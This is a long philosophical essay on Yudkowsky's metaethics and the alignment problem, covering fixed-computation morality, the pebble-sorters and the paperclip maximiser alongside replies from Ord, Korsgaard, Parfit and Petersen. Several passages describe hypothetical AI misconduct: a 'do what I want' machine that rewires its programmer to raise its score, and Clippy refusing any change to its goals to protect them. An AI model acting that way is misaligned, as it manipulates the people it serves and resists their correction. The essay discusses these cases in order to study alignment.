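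One commenter asked whether the arguments that count are those that would move us to act or those that would get us to agree that an act is moral. If they only need to get our agreement, we still have to say what we are agreeing to. Another said that he gave his own interests far more weight in his planning than in his moral judgment, and asked whether enough reflection would remove the difference. Yudkowsky acknowledged that there ought to be a separate word for the part of our values that concerns other people and that we expect others to share, and that this part does not always win. This is a gap in the essay, because its "should" sometimes covers everything a person cares about and sometimes only the moral part. A person deciding whether to give away most of her savings could easily get different answers from the two meanings.

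Yudkowsky also replies to Moore. He agrees that we can sensibly ask why it was right to stop the train, and that "because the child lived" is an informative answer. He compares this to asking why 2 + 2 = 4. Asking why happiness is good is more like asking why 4 = 4, because happiness is one of the things we are already asking about when we ask what is good. "Is this enormous function right?" would likewise become "Is A the same as A?" if anyone could write out both sides in full. Since nobody can, it still sounds like a real question. The textbook definition of continuity suggested the same defence, that a correct definition needn't be obvious to people who use the word. Yudkowsky's reply also assumes that the person asking and the person answering have the same function in mind, which several commenters immediately denied.

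### Ord's summary, and a machine told to do what its programmer wants

Ord wrote again to ask whether this was a fair summary: "'I should X' means that I would attempt to X were I fully informed." He described a fully informed person as having all the relevant empirical information and access to all the best relevant philosophical arguments. He extended the summary to judgments about others, so that if Anna judges that Ben should apologise, she is judging that she would want him to if she were fully informed. Ord thought the summary had merits, since Anna can be wrong, other people can argue with her, and "should" reduces to the simpler idea of wanting. But he noted that whether a judgment is correct depends on who makes it, so Anna could be correct that Ben should apologise while Carl was correct that he shouldn't.

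Yudkowsky thought the summary was wrong. Because Ord was a professional philosopher, Yudkowsky took the misunderstanding as a sign that he needed to explain his view better, and on 8 August he published *Morality as Fixed Computation*. It begins where his own thinking on the subject began, with a problem in designing artificial intelligence. Suppose a programmer builds a very capable machine that acts on the principle "Do what I want". The machine acts to get the highest score it can, and it gives possible outcomes these scores.

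| What the programmer wants | What exists | Score |
|---|---|---|
| X, weakly | 20 of X | 20 |
| Y, strongly | 20 of X | 0 |
| X, weakly | 30 of Y | 0 |
| Y, strongly | 30 of Y | 60 |

The numbers fit a rule that gives one point per unit of anything the programmer weakly wants, two points per unit of anything he strongly wants, and zero for everything else.

Suppose the programmer at first weakly wants X, which is hard to get, while Y is easy to get. If the machine leaves him unchanged and obtains twenty of X, it scores 20. If it makes thirty of Y without changing him, it scores nothing, because he doesn't want Y. If it first alters him so that he strongly wants Y and then makes thirty of Y, it scores 60. It will therefore alter him, and it has no need to stop at thirty. Yudkowsky suggests that Y might be iron atoms, which are very stable, and he thinks this machine would destroy the world.

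The machine is following its instruction correctly. By its scoring rule, a man who craves iron and has plenty of it is better off than the same man with a few of the things he used to care about. Yudkowsky says we don't judge futures this way, or we would be delighted to have someone make us crave something easy to get. One commenter wasn't sure, since ascetics train themselves to want less and plenty of people would take a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another replied that these people change what they want as a means, while their final goals stay the same. That seems right about the juice, which people want to enjoy for the sake of their health and pleasant meals. It is less clearly right about an ascetic who comes to care about different things altogether.

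Yudkowsky considers three patches to the design and rejects them all. If the score were limited, the machine would still have a motive to make the programmer want something it could almost certainly supply. A ban on changing the programmer would stop the machine from talking to him, because talking to people changes them. If the ban covered only certain ways of changing him, a sufficiently clever machine would look for others.

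Commenters suggested a better patch: score outcomes by what the programmer wanted before anyone switched the machine on. He did not want Y then, so the last row of the table now scores 0, and the machine gains nothing by altering him. This blocks the failure in the table, so Yudkowsky's flat statement that no patch is possible seems too strong. But a machine switched on in 1800 by a man who wanted to own slaves would keep supplying him with slaves, even if he later heard an argument that changed his mind. So besides holding a person's wants fixed, the machine needs some way to allow for the changes that an argument would make.

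### Two calculators

Yudkowsky compares the machine with a strange calculator. When someone presses "2", "+" and "3" on an ordinary calculator, it computes the answer to "What is 2 + 3?" The strange one computes the answer to "What does this calculator output when you press '2', '+' and '3'?" The ordinary calculator is correct only if it displays 5, but the strange one is correct whether it displays 5, 7 or 1,000, because the question it answers is about its own output.

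Yudkowsky compares people who wonder what they should do to the ordinary calculator. They ask something like "What will save my friends from getting hurt, and how can we all have more fun?", and the answer doesn't depend on what they decide. If they were asking "What will I decide to do?", every decision would automatically be the right one. He therefore replaces Ord's summary with the proposal that "I should X" means that X answers the first question, expanded to include the thousand or so other concerns that belong in it. He says that "right" refers to a fixed question, or perhaps a fixed framework, since some arguments can change a person's final goals and even her ideas about what counts as a moral argument.

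Ord's summary can fairly be classed with the strange calculator, because it implies that whatever a fully informed Anna attempted would be right. Anna can still make mistakes on his account, but only because she may be wrong about what she would attempt if she were fully informed. The summary also has trouble with the pill. If Yudkowsky took it, and no fact or argument could undo its effects, he would attempt to kill people even when fully informed. Ord's summary implies that he then should, unless "I" refers to Yudkowsky as he actually is, without the pill, and Ord hadn't said that it does.

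The comparison with calculators also explains why Yudkowsky thinks the design problem is hard. Suppose the ordinary calculator had to build a machine that gives the right answers, but couldn't print out the question built into its own transistors. The new machine would have to examine the calculator, find the question there, and answer it. Yudkowsky warns against rewarding the machine whenever its answer fits whatever question the calculator contains, because the machine could then do well by changing the question.

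### A person's question and its extrapolation

Ord replied that he still couldn't see where the fixed question came from. He suggested calling the question Q_P for each person P, so that when P says "I should X", it means that X answers Q_P. He then asked how Q_P is generated.

Yudkowsky thought Ord might mean one of three things. If he was asking what caused P to have this question, the answer is human evolution and the history of the ideas P has inherited. If he was asking how a machine could get a copy of the question, the machine would have to examine P's brain. And if he was asking what justifies Q_P, P can only answer by appealing to Q_P itself, although she might find some of its parts unattractive when she considers them one at a time.

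He then added a second symbol. Q_P is a starting state that includes a specification of how it can change. EV_Q_P is its extrapolation, the result of working through those changes. The idea came from his earlier work on machines in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which set out what a "Friendly AI" should aim at.

Ord asked him to apply this to a simple case in which Mary values only her own pleasure. If she heard certain arguments, she would come to value the sum of everyone's pleasure, and no other argument would ever change her values. Ord asked whether Q_Mary is the question of what maximises Mary's pleasure or of what maximises everyone's. Yudkowsky answered that Q_Mary includes the first question together with Mary's responsiveness to the arguments that would change it. EV_Q_Mary may well be the question of what maximises everyone's pleasure. He thought that people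 ordinarily use "should" in a way that allows for arguments they haven't heard, so the word is best taken to refer to EV_Q_Mary.

Ord had already said that his summary gave this result. A fully informed Mary would have heard the arguments, so she would want to maximise everyone's pleasure. The two accounts therefore agree about what Mary should do, despite Yudkowsky's objections to the summary.

### Drugs, arguments and values at three times

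The accounts differ over which changes in preference count as moral progress. Ord asked whether, if P's preferences change later, she now means something different by "should" or was mistaken at one of the two times. Yudkowsky said it depends on how the change came about. If it came from something already in Q_P or its extrapolation, P has made moral progress and is still within the same frame of reference. If an unfriendly machine rewired her brain against her will, it has harmed her, and something other than "should" now directs her actions.

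Someone asked what would follow if Mary strongly opposed any change to her values. Yudkowsky said that a drug is not an argument, and that she could reject it on moral grounds even though it would alter what she wanted. He recognised that some religious fundamentalists would also object to letting arguments change their values. He held that it is always legitimate for facts to change a person's values, and added that this was itself a moral judgment of his. Someone else asked whether hitting a person with an iron rod counts as an argument. A blow to the head can change what someone values, so the account needs a reason to exclude it.

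Ord pressed the point with a case in which P's values change twice. With her first values, P would approve of her second, and with her second she would approve of her third, but with her first she would not approve of her third. Ord asked whether two good changes had added up to a bad one. Yudkowsky replied, "That's progress," and remarked that the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of our civilisation.

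This is a good answer if the Greek's horror is a mistake by his own standards. Perhaps he would have given up slavery if he had heard the right arguments, and then the extrapolation of his values already includes our view of it, though he doesn't know this. But Ord's pattern also fits a man who becomes cruel by small steps, each acceptable to him just before he took it, so approval at each step cannot distinguish the two cases. Yudkowsky has to say that the Greek changed his views because of acceptable arguments and the cruel man because of something else, so he needs a standard for what is acceptable.

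Another commenter asked why Yudkowsky would not state the standard as an ideal, such as having heard and understood all the relevant arguments. Yudkowsky said he would gladly do so if he thought he could get away with it, but he couldn't in work on artificial intelligence, because "relevant" already assumes the distinction between acceptable and unacceptable influences. He had made the same complaint about Ord's phrase "best arguments". Ord replied that he meant only the most convincing ones, as in "the best available scientific theory". That makes the standard factual but doesn't solve the problem, because a skilled demagogue can be very convincing.

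Yudkowsky also could not let the ideal define itself, with EV_Q_P being whatever EV_Q_P implies it should be. In programming terms, he explained, a function that has to call itself before it can return anything may never finish. If we instead treat the definition as a condition to be met, more than one thing may meet it. Suppose that one way of extrapolating Mary's values allows only arguments, that another also allows drugs, and that each leads to values that would make Mary approve of the method used. Both then meet the condition, which is the same fault the strange calculator had.

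EV_Q_P must therefore be built from Q_P in a definite order, with each step using only results that are already available. The first step has to use P's present, flawed standards to decide which influences count. Yudkowsky accepted that this choice would be a guess and open to moral challenge. He also accepted that hearing the same arguments in a different order might lead P to different conclusions, a problem that became central to later criticism.

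Yudkowsky thought much of this was unnecessary for everyday purposes, since anyone who tells you a true fact that affects your moral views is helping you. He was more worried about a superintelligence that could search huge numbers of possible sequences of arguments. He said he would trust some machines to give him drugs, but would not trust others to tell him true facts.

### Comparison with the rigidified definition

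Yudkowsky's account closely resembles the rigidified definition of value, but it uses P's present question instead of our actual dispositions, and extrapolation instead of ideal conditions. On both accounts, killing would still be wrong if a pill made everyone want to kill, and people can be mistaken about what is right. The patch that scores outcomes by what the programmer wanted before the machine was switched on serves the same purpose as the word "actually" in the rigidified definition.

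In 2012 Yudkowsky wrote that several philosophers had compared his view to rigid designation and that he disagreed, but he seems to have taken the term to mean that a word refers to something intrinsically. What he says about the pill commits him to treating "right" as rigid in the philosophers' sense.

Yudkowsky disagrees with the dispositional theorists about what a moral judgment describes. If the rigidified definition gives the meaning of "good", then someone who calls a rescue good is saying something about how people like us would respond to it. Yudkowsky thinks she is talking about things like whether the child lived and whether anyone else got hurt. Facts about her brain explain why she uses "good" to refer to that question and not another, but the question isn't about her brain. His account is closer to how moral thinking seems from the inside, since a person at the switch is thinking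 about the child. The disagreement doesn't affect which acts are right, provided that both theories idealise people in the same way.

A later entry on the wiki Arbital, *normative extrapolated volition*, narrows even this gap. It presents the theory that when we ask what is right, we are asking for the result of a logical function over possible states of the world. On this theory, the function is "analytically identical" to extrapolating our current way of making decisions, for example by supposing that we knew more. If so, our dispositions are again part of the meaning of "right", and "current" has the same function as "actually".

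More importantly, Lewis and Yudkowsky differ over who decides what counts as ideal. Lewis specified the ideal conditions in advance, as full imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question. Yudkowsky uses P's own standards to determine which influences should count, which brings him closer to Jackson, whose mature folk morality is likewise the outcome of people arguing from their current moral views. Yudkowsky's 2008 account is best understood as a rigidified dispositional theory in which the ideal conditions are open to moral argument. Lewis's worry about rigidifying therefore applies to it too, since people who had grown up with the pill could correctly call killing "right" in their own language.

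## Why a paperclip maximiser does not find its own reasoning mistaken

If "right" refers to a fixed question, a sufficiently intelligent machine should be able to work out the answer, but it would not necessarily act on it. Yudkowsky once believed something like the opposite. In *Could Anything Be Right?* (July 2008), he recalls that in 1999 he was convinced he knew nothing about morality, but trusted that a superintelligence built without any moral ideas would reason its way to the truth. For all he knew, morality might require human extinction, and if so, he saw no virtue in opposing it.

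Yudkowsky later decided that this made no sense. To find out what is right, a machine has to run a particular computation, and someone who knew nothing at all about morality would have no reason to expect one computation rather than another to find the answer. He quotes Marcello Herreshoff's remark that people run a program only when they don't know its output but do know something important about that output. Someone who multiplies two large numbers on a calculator doesn't know what number will appear, but she knows that it will be their product. Yudkowsky concluded that a machine with a different starting point may be computing the answer to a different question when it works out what to do next.

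### Why no argument moves every mind

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), Yudkowsky gives two reasons for thinking that no argument could convince every possible mind.

The first argument relies on the number of possible minds. Even if we consider only minds that could be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, a claim about all of them has about two to the power of a trillion chances to be false. This argument is weak because a claim can be true of every mind however many there are. For example, all of those minds could also be specified in two trillion bits. People who believe in a universally compelling argument think that something about being a mind guarantees agreement, so they won't accept that each extra mind is another chance for the argument to fail.

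The second, better reason is that a mind is a physical process, so agreeing with an argument is a physical event. Suppose that in one machine this event is a certain transistor putting out +3 volts at a certain moment. An engineer could build a second machine just like the first, except that at that moment a little grey man climbs out of a trapdoor under the transistor and sets it to −3 volts. The second machine receives the same argument and disagrees. For the second machine to agree anyway, Yudkowsky says, a little blue woman whom nobody built into it would have to appear from nowhere and strangle the grey man.

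He suspects that people who resist this are picturing a reasonable core inside the machine that reads the program and overrules it when it is silly. A machine has such a core only if somebody builds one, and the core is then part of the program. Taking away everything a mind starts with would leave something like a rock, not a perfectly open-minded philosopher.

One reply is that the machine with the grey man is broken. A calculator rigged to display 6 when someone adds 2 and 3 casts no doubt on arithmetic, and people who speak of universally compelling arguments usually mean arguments that would persuade any rational mind. This reply is fair, and it also removes a reason to worry that morality is arbitrary. The 2013 post *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* points out that Yudkowsky's argument applies to every subject. If it doesn't make mathematics arbitrary, it doesn't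 by itself make morality arbitrary either, which was Smith's point about addition. It is still unclear whether Clippy, which reasons very well about steel, is broken in the same way as the calculator.

### What a belief needs in order to move anyone

Part of the answer depends on how beliefs lead to action. In Lewis Carroll's dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", the Tortoise accepts two premises of a simple proof in geometry but not the conclusion. Achilles asks him to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true then so is the conclusion. The Tortoise accepts this too, but still not the conclusion. Achilles can keep adding premises forever, but the Tortoise lacks the habit of drawing conclusions from premises, and no further premise will give it to him.

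*Created Already In Motion* (July 2008) applies this to action, using the invented word "fuzzle". Suppose a mind believes that if a toddler is on the train tracks, pulling her off is fuzzle, and also believes that a toddler is on the tracks. If it can draw conclusions, it will conclude that pulling her off is fuzzle. It won't act on that conclusion unless it also has a process that does whatever it labels "fuzzle". Proving to it that minds with such a process are more fuzzle wouldn't help either, unless it already tended to rebuild itself in whatever way it believed to be more fuzzle.

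One reader objected that the Tortoise could now demand a second process to run the first, then a third to run the second. Yudkowsky replied that processes "don't say things; they do things", so a process doesn't need another one to run it. Another reader pointed out that a mind does everything it decides to do, moral or not, so "fuzzle" seems to mean "chosen" and not "morally right". This is a good criticism of the example as an account of moral language. It doesn't affect the point about Clippy, which could hold any number of true beliefs about what is right and still have no process that turns them into action.

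### Checking a mind with that same mind

Clippy might examine itself to find out whether something is wrong. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (July 2008), Yudkowsky considers what such an examination could involve, using examples about belief. Suppose someone has drawn nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. If you assumed at the start that the urn's maker had picked the chance of red at random, with every value equally likely, you should now think the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. If you assumed the urn began with ten balls of each colour, and nobody has put any back, then seven of the remaining eleven are red and you should say 7/11. Neither answer contains an error in reasoning, and they differ because the starting assumptions differ.

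Yudkowsky also imagines minds that think the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. Asked why they keep relying on a rule that always fails, they answer, "Because it's never worked for us before!" He has no argument that would persuade them. He has to use his own brain to judge whether to trust it, but he insists that this is different from refusing to question it. He also distinguishes it from trusting a sheet of paper with two claims written on it, that everything on the paper is true and that a helium atom weighs 20 grams. Nothing about how the paper came to be would explain why it was right, whereas natural selection would have quickly eliminated brains that reasoned as the imagined minds do.

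Like us, a paperclip maximiser can only review its goal with the mind it already has. In one respect it is better placed than a mind that expects the sun not to rise because it always has. That mind will find itself wrong every morning, but the maximiser's goal doesn't predict anything, so no observation can show it to be wrong. This difference between predictions and goals also causes trouble for us, because natural selection is a fairly good reason to trust our brains about where the food is and a much poorer one to trust them about what is right.

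### The pebble-sorters

*Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (August 2008) is a parable about a species that cares only about piling pebbles into heaps of the correct size. The pebble-sorters think the only good reason to eat or to have children is to sort more pebbles. They can tell that 23 and 29 are correct, but they can't explain why, and they are unsure about bigger heaps. A leader called Biko proclaimed a heap of 91 correct, and educated opinion took centuries to turn against him. Later two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19, two numbers whose product is 1,957.

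The correct heaps are the ones with a prime number of pebbles. Biko was wrong because 91 is 7 × 13, and the philosopher had found that 1,957 is 19 × 103. The sorters have therefore made real progress without knowing what they were making progress towards. (One early reader didn't notice the primes either until someone mentioned them in the comments.)

A group of cynics, the Heap Relativists, say that fashions in heaps change without making progress. They are the only sorters who worry about artificial intelligence, because they think a machine might decide that heaps of 8 were correct. The others find this too silly to discuss and keep combining algorithms in the hope of producing intelligence. They argue that smarter creatures have always built better heaps, so a machine with a planet-sized brain would surely see at once that 8 was wrong.

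Both groups confuse whether the machine would know that 8 is incorrect with whether it would care. One commenter argued that a superintelligence would easily work out that the sorters meant primes, so a machine programmed to make "correct" heaps would never make a heap of 8. Another replied that he, too, knew that 8 was incorrect, and asked whether he was now going to devote his life to sorting pebbles. The first commenter would be right if the programmers had managed to make the machine want whatever they meant by "correct", but that is the difficult part.

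The parable works well because we understand primes but feel no urge to pile up 103 pebbles. It is less useful for deciding whether morality is one definite property, since everybody already accepts that being prime is one.

### Ten tonnes of steel and two pills

Suppose the person and Clippy have ten tonnes of steel, enough to equip a hospital that will save 100 lives or to make ten million one-gram paperclips. They agree about what will happen in each case.

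| Use of the steel | Lives saved | Paperclips made | Person's ranking | Clippy's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 100 | 0 | 1st | 2nd |
| Paperclips | 0 | 10,000,000 | 2nd | 1st |

Both of them would refuse a pill that gave them the other's values. The person works out that if she took hers she would want only paperclips, so she would make ten million of them and a hundred people would die. Clippy works out that if it took its pill it would build the hospital, and would make neither those ten million paperclips nor any later ones.

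Clippy would take the pill if someone reliably promised to make more paperclips in return than Clippy could ever make by staying as it was, and the person might take hers if that were the only way to save a thousand people. Each would be pleased after taking the pill, since a Clippy that had come to care about patients would be glad of the hospital. But neither counts this future satisfaction in the pill's favour, because each judges the future by its present ranking. An agent that did count it would be like the machine that rewired its programmer to crave iron. Bostrom states the general principle that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it keeps them, so it usually has a reason to protect them, whatever they are. He calls this goal-content integrity.

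In *By Which It May Be Judged*, Yudkowsky invents words for how Clippy reasons when it turns down the pill. A person considering a change to her values asks whether it would be justified, but Clippy looks for "clippyflurph" instead. It finds no clippyflurph for preserving life, so it regards preserving life as "unclipperiffic", much as a person regards piling up paperclips as arbitrary. Yudkowsky says that being unclipperiffic is no more a way of being arbitrary than the number 17 is a right triangle, so Clippy and the person do not hold different opinions about what is arbitrary. He expects Clippy's feelings, if it has any, to differ from ours as sound differs from sight, so that its preferred option would feel "moreclippy" rather than better.

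Yudkowsky agrees that Clippy's goal is arbitrary and that nothing justifies it. But while we check whether a goal is arbitrary or justified, Clippy would do so only if checking led to more paperclips, so it does not find its own reasoning mistaken.

He adds that logical facts can affect the world only when some part of the world computes them, and that Clippy doesn't compute "life is better than paperclips" any more than a pocket calculator does. Taken literally, the second claim is too strong. If Clippy wanted to talk the hospital's guards into going home, it might need to predict their moral judgments in detail, and it could become very good at computing *M* to do so. But it wouldn't use the results to choose its goals. Yudkowsky made a similar point in his online discussion with David Pearce, where he insisted that paperclip maximisers would know perfectly well that they were making people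 unhappy.

### Four claims about Clippy

The example makes it easier to separate four claims.

1. Clippy makes no mistake of fact.
2. Clippy makes no mistake of logic.
3. Clippy may know exactly what people call right without being moved by it.
4. What Clippy does is wrong.

The steel and pills examples illustrate the first three claims but do not support the fourth, which depends on what "wrong" means. The fourth claim is also independent of the other three, since a paperclip maximiser that was very bad at logic could still do wrong by melting down a hospital.

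Philosophers who think reason would correct Clippy generally accept the fourth claim. They disagree with Yudkowsky about what Clippy has overlooked. Some think it has made a mistake in practical reasoning, which would count against the second claim if "logic" covers reasoning about what to do. Others think it doesn't know something about suffering.

### Korsgaard, and the agent who is not an agent

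According to Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, Christine Korsgaard is perhaps the best defender of the Kantian position. Her view is a form of constitutivism, the thesis that the standards for acting well come from what it is to act at all. A house that lets in the rain is a bad house whatever its builder thinks about rain, because keeping out the weather is part of what a house is for. Korsgaard thinks action has built-in standards of the same kind.

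Her argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) is roughly that a person can step back from her impulses and ask whether they give her reasons. When she decides that they do, she treats her goal as worth pursuing. It is worth pursuing only because she, a being who can reflect and choose, has made it her goal. She must therefore value her own capacity to reflect and choose. Because reasons are by nature shareable, she must also value that capacity in others. If this is correct, Clippy takes on a commitment to the patients merely by having a goal and acting on it, and it breaks that commitment when it melts down the hospital.

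Clippy could reject the step about where a goal gets its worth. Its reason for wanting paperclips isn't that it chose them, and it would rank highly a universe full of paperclips in which it had never existed. Petersen reports a more direct objection from Allan Gibbard, that a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering in the world seems possible.

In the 2006 paper "Agency, Shmagency", David Enoch raised an objection that works even if Korsgaard's argument has no gap. Suppose that only something with the commitments she describes counts as an agent. We can then define a "shmagent" as something that plans and gets things done much as an agent does, but without those commitments. Enoch asks why anyone should care about being an agent rather than a shmagent. Clippy could accept Korsgaard's whole analysis, admit that it has never performed an action in her sense, and keep making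 paperclips.

Constitutivists usually reply that nobody can ask this question from outside agency. Anyone who wants a reason to be an agent is already deliberating, and so is already an agent. Enoch answers that being unable to leave a game doesn't give you a reason to win it. The constitutivists' reply has some force against a human sceptic, who is deliberating about what she has reason to do, but much less against Clippy. If the standard for being an agent is low enough for Clippy to meet, Korsgaard has to show that meeting it commits an agent to morality, and the coherent Caligula makes that hard to believe. If the standard is higher, Clippy doesn't meet it, and so it violates no standard that applies to it.

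### Pain on a future Tuesday

Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays has no false beliefs. He knows that he will suffer, and when Tuesday comes he will mind the pain as much as anyone would. If Parfit is right that the man is still irrational, then preferring paperclips to patients may be irrational too.

Petersen describes Hortense, a character Sharon Street invented to examine what such a life would be like. To save a little money on anaesthetic, Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel it, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Her Tuesday self will know every detail of the plot. Hortense is clearly irrational, but she fails by her own standards, because she can't stick to a plan.

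Street also imagined a man whose indifference to pain would be perfectly coherent. Because of some strange evolutionary history, he is completely indifferent to pain every Tuesday, though he still feels it. Petersen agrees that this man is coherent, and suggests that he avoids the same thing all week, the distress that pain normally causes. Street calls such people ideally coherent eccentrics. She thinks that once we imagine them in enough detail, they no longer seem to be making a mistake, and that what matters to anyone is contingent in the same way.

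Clippy is much more like the second character than like Hortense. It wants paperclips as much on Tuesdays as on Wednesdays and, unlike Hortense, never needs thugs to make it keep an appointment.

Parfit could reply that his complaint is arbitrariness, not incoherence. The man's preference is arbitrary because pain on a Tuesday is just as bad as pain on any other day, and caring only about a certain shape of bent wire is arbitrary too. Yudkowsky agrees about the wire, but would add that Clippy isn't trying to avoid being arbitrary. Both therefore think Clippy has no good reason for its goal, but they disagree, in part, about whether to call that a failure of reason. Parfit's wider use of "reason" is hard to defend without an account of how Clippy could notice the failure, and the Tuesday example does not provide one.

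### Whether agony is bad in itself

One opponent thinks Clippy is missing a fact. *By Which It May Be Judged* quotes this opponent, whom Yudkowsky describes only as a famous early transhumanist (an advocate of using technology to transform human life). This person held that the badness of agony is "built into the nature of the experience itself", and that only a zombie would fail to prefer Heaven to Hell. Pearce defended a similar view in his discussion with Yudkowsky.

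1. There is a fact about what it is like to be a patient in agony.
2. Nobody fully knows this fact without having felt the agony or re-created it.
3. Nobody can feel agony without wanting it to stop.
4. So anyone who knew all the facts about the patients would want their agony to stop.

On this argument, Clippy knows what is on the patients' charts but doesn't know what their pain is like. Yudkowsky himself gives the second step some support when he remarks that an exact description of how the brain represents blue wouldn't look blue to the person reading it. The third step is very plausible for ordinary pain.

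Yudkowsky argues that the feeling of being compelled is just how our own motivation appears from the inside. When we imagine another mind that fully understands happiness or pain, we imagine it having our feeling, and so being moved as we are. This may explain why the argument is attractive, but it doesn't show that the third step is false.

Pearce unintentionally provided some evidence against that step. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought that a mind without motivation couldn't be happy, and noted that heroin is said to produce pure bliss without desire. If bliss can occur without motivation, someone could know exactly what it is like and not be moved to produce more of it. Yudkowsky replied that heroin users want the drug again once it has worn off, though he said he was near the limits of what he could be confident about. Agony may be more closely tied to motivation than bliss is, but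 that still has to be shown.

The last step has a bigger problem. If Clippy re-creates a patient's agony in itself and desperately wants it to stop, the easiest way to stop it is to stop re-creating it, which does nothing for the patient. To reach the conclusion, we need a further premise, that anyone who sees what is bad about their own pain must see that the same pain is equally bad in anyone else. Most people would accept that premise, but it is a moral one, or close to it, and Clippy could know what pain feels like without accepting it.

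Clippy could also treat the experience as it treated the pill. If it predicted that feeling a patient's agony would turn it against making paperclips, it would avoid feeling that agony. There would then be a fact Clippy didn't know, and the first of the four claims would be false as stated. But Clippy's decision not to find out would still be correct by its own ranking.

### Petersen's coherent superintelligence

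Petersen accepts that a coherent Caligula may be possible, but he argues that a superintelligence would have certain beliefs that make coherence lead to ethics. He first argues that even "maximise paperclips" is much too vague to program directly. Do staples count? What about a paperclip twenty nanometres long, or one that snaps when anybody uses it, or one in a simulated world? Does something still count as a paperclip if all the paper, and everyone who might have used it, has been turned into paperclips? Nobody could answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was.

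People seem to learn what they ultimately want, as Scrooge does when he comes to value company over cash. For a machine to do the same seems impossible at first. If it adjusts its goal to meet some standard, then meeting that standard was its real goal all along. If there is no standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. Petersen suggests that the standard is coherence, which is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. A machine that found that its goals both required and forbade paperclips under twenty nanometres would have to resolve the conflict by considering everything else it believed and wanted.

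Coherence also has to extend over time, as Hortense's troubles show. Petersen argues that for a program that can copy itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant that carries on the same goals. So a machine that wants its future selves to share its goals should want the same of its descendants. Petersen applies the same reasoning to the past. The machine's designers had goals that led to its existence, so it should interpret its goal in light of theirs. It would work out that they wanted paperclips people could use, which would already make it much less dangerous. The designers' goals are also connected with other people's, and a machine that tried to make all these goals fit together would be doing something very like ethical reasoning.

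The step from descendants to designers is the most open to doubt. Clippy protects its future goals because that leads to more paperclips, which gives it no reason to serve the goals of people who came before it. If it discovered that its designers had wanted something else, going along with them would mean making fewer paperclips. Petersen can reply that a machine still learning its goal doesn't yet have one to protect, so its designers' intentions are evidence of what that goal is. That seems right if the builders have somehow made the machine care about getting their intentions right. But a machine could also settle the meaning of "paperclip" by some other coherent rule and ignore everyone's intentions.

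Petersen put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. He also admitted that his argument doesn't cover a machine with a simple goal that needs no learning, such as making as many objects as possible of a precisely specified alloy, size and shape. If a goal like that is enough for genuine superintelligence, he wrote, "we would still be in serious trouble". The Clippy that turned down the pill has exactly this kind of goal, so his argument is about how likely such a machine is, not whether it would be making a mistake.

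### Stones in nests, 2025

Yudkowsky has since used a parable like the pebble-sorters to argue about likelihood as well. One chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opens with intelligent aliens who care intensely about the number of stones in their nests. Yudkowsky and Soares then remark that most alien species, if they could have things just as they liked, probably wouldn't choose a civilisation in which every home contained a large prime number of stones, because there are too many other things to want. They think it just as safe to predict that powerful artificial minds, made by anything like current methods, would not choose a future full of happy, free people.

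The 2008 parable only had to show that a mind could be intelligent without caring about correct heaps. The 2025 argument has to show more, because the number of possible goals doesn't determine how probable each one is. A reader in an online discussion of the book objected that the argument seemed to prove too much. He granted that a small target is easier to miss than a large one, but said that the people who build these machines are aiming at it, so we need some further reason to think they will miss. Another reader replied that the important question is whether anyone can steer a machine towards the target at all.

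## Whether the view is relativism, and whether agents with different values disagree

Yudkowsky thinks Clippy would do wrong by melting down the hospital, although nothing in its own reasoning would lead it to that conclusion. Some of his first readers thought a relativist could say exactly the same, and Allan Crossman said so in the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*. Yudkowsky had written there that everyone who isn't a relativist knows instinctively that "What should I do?" is a different question from "How can I do whatever I want?" Crossman replied that this confuses relativism with egoism, since plenty of relativists care about other people. He defined a relativist as someone who thinks there is no universal standard for judging moral claims. He agreed that whether an act is good by a given person's concerns is an objective matter, but he saw nothing that could make one person's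 concerns more correct than another's, except the standards those concerns already contain. He did not intend this as an argument against Yudkowsky's view.

The charge of relativism is easy to state with Ord's symbol Q_P, which stands for the question person P is asking when she asks what she should do. Ord did not call the view relativist.

1. When P says "X is right", she means that X answers Q_P.
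2. Different speakers may have different questions.
3. So one speaker can truly say "X is right" while another truly says "X is not right" about the same act.
4. A view with that consequence is a form of relativism.

One reader thought the second step was false of human beings, because Yudkowsky took everyone to be asking the same question. Yudkowsky was more cautious, and wrote in the same discussion that nothing guarantees moral argument would lead people to a single system of values. Even if it did, that would be a lucky fact about human psychology, and the charge would still apply to humans and Clippy.

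Relativists can judge anything by their own standards, including a paperclip maximiser. Another reader, who was willing to call the maximiser an abomination, thought a relativist would have to say that nobody can meaningfully judge anything so alien. But someone who declines to judge outsiders is following a rule of tolerance, which is a moral rule and not part of relativism.

### One place or two

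Yudkowsky rejects the charge of relativism because he takes "right" to be a function of the situation alone, as in his example of the pill. That makes it a one-place predicate, like "is prime", rather than a two-place one, like "is taller than". A relativist treats "right" as a two-place predicate with one place usually left unspoken, so "melting it down is right" is short for "melting it down is right by P's standards". P may be the person acting or the person speaking, depending on the relativist.

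The hospital example shows that these differences are real. The table gives the truth-value of two statements depending on whether "right" refers to the agent's standards, the speaker's standards, or the fixed function *M*.

| Statement | Agent's standards | Speaker's standards | *M* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person says, "It is right for Clippy to melt down the hospital" | True | False | False |
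| Clippy says, "It is right for me to melt down the hospital" | True | True | False |

The last entry assumes that Clippy is speaking English and using our word. If it is using a word of its own that happens to sound the same, its statement may be true, but then it isn't about what is right.

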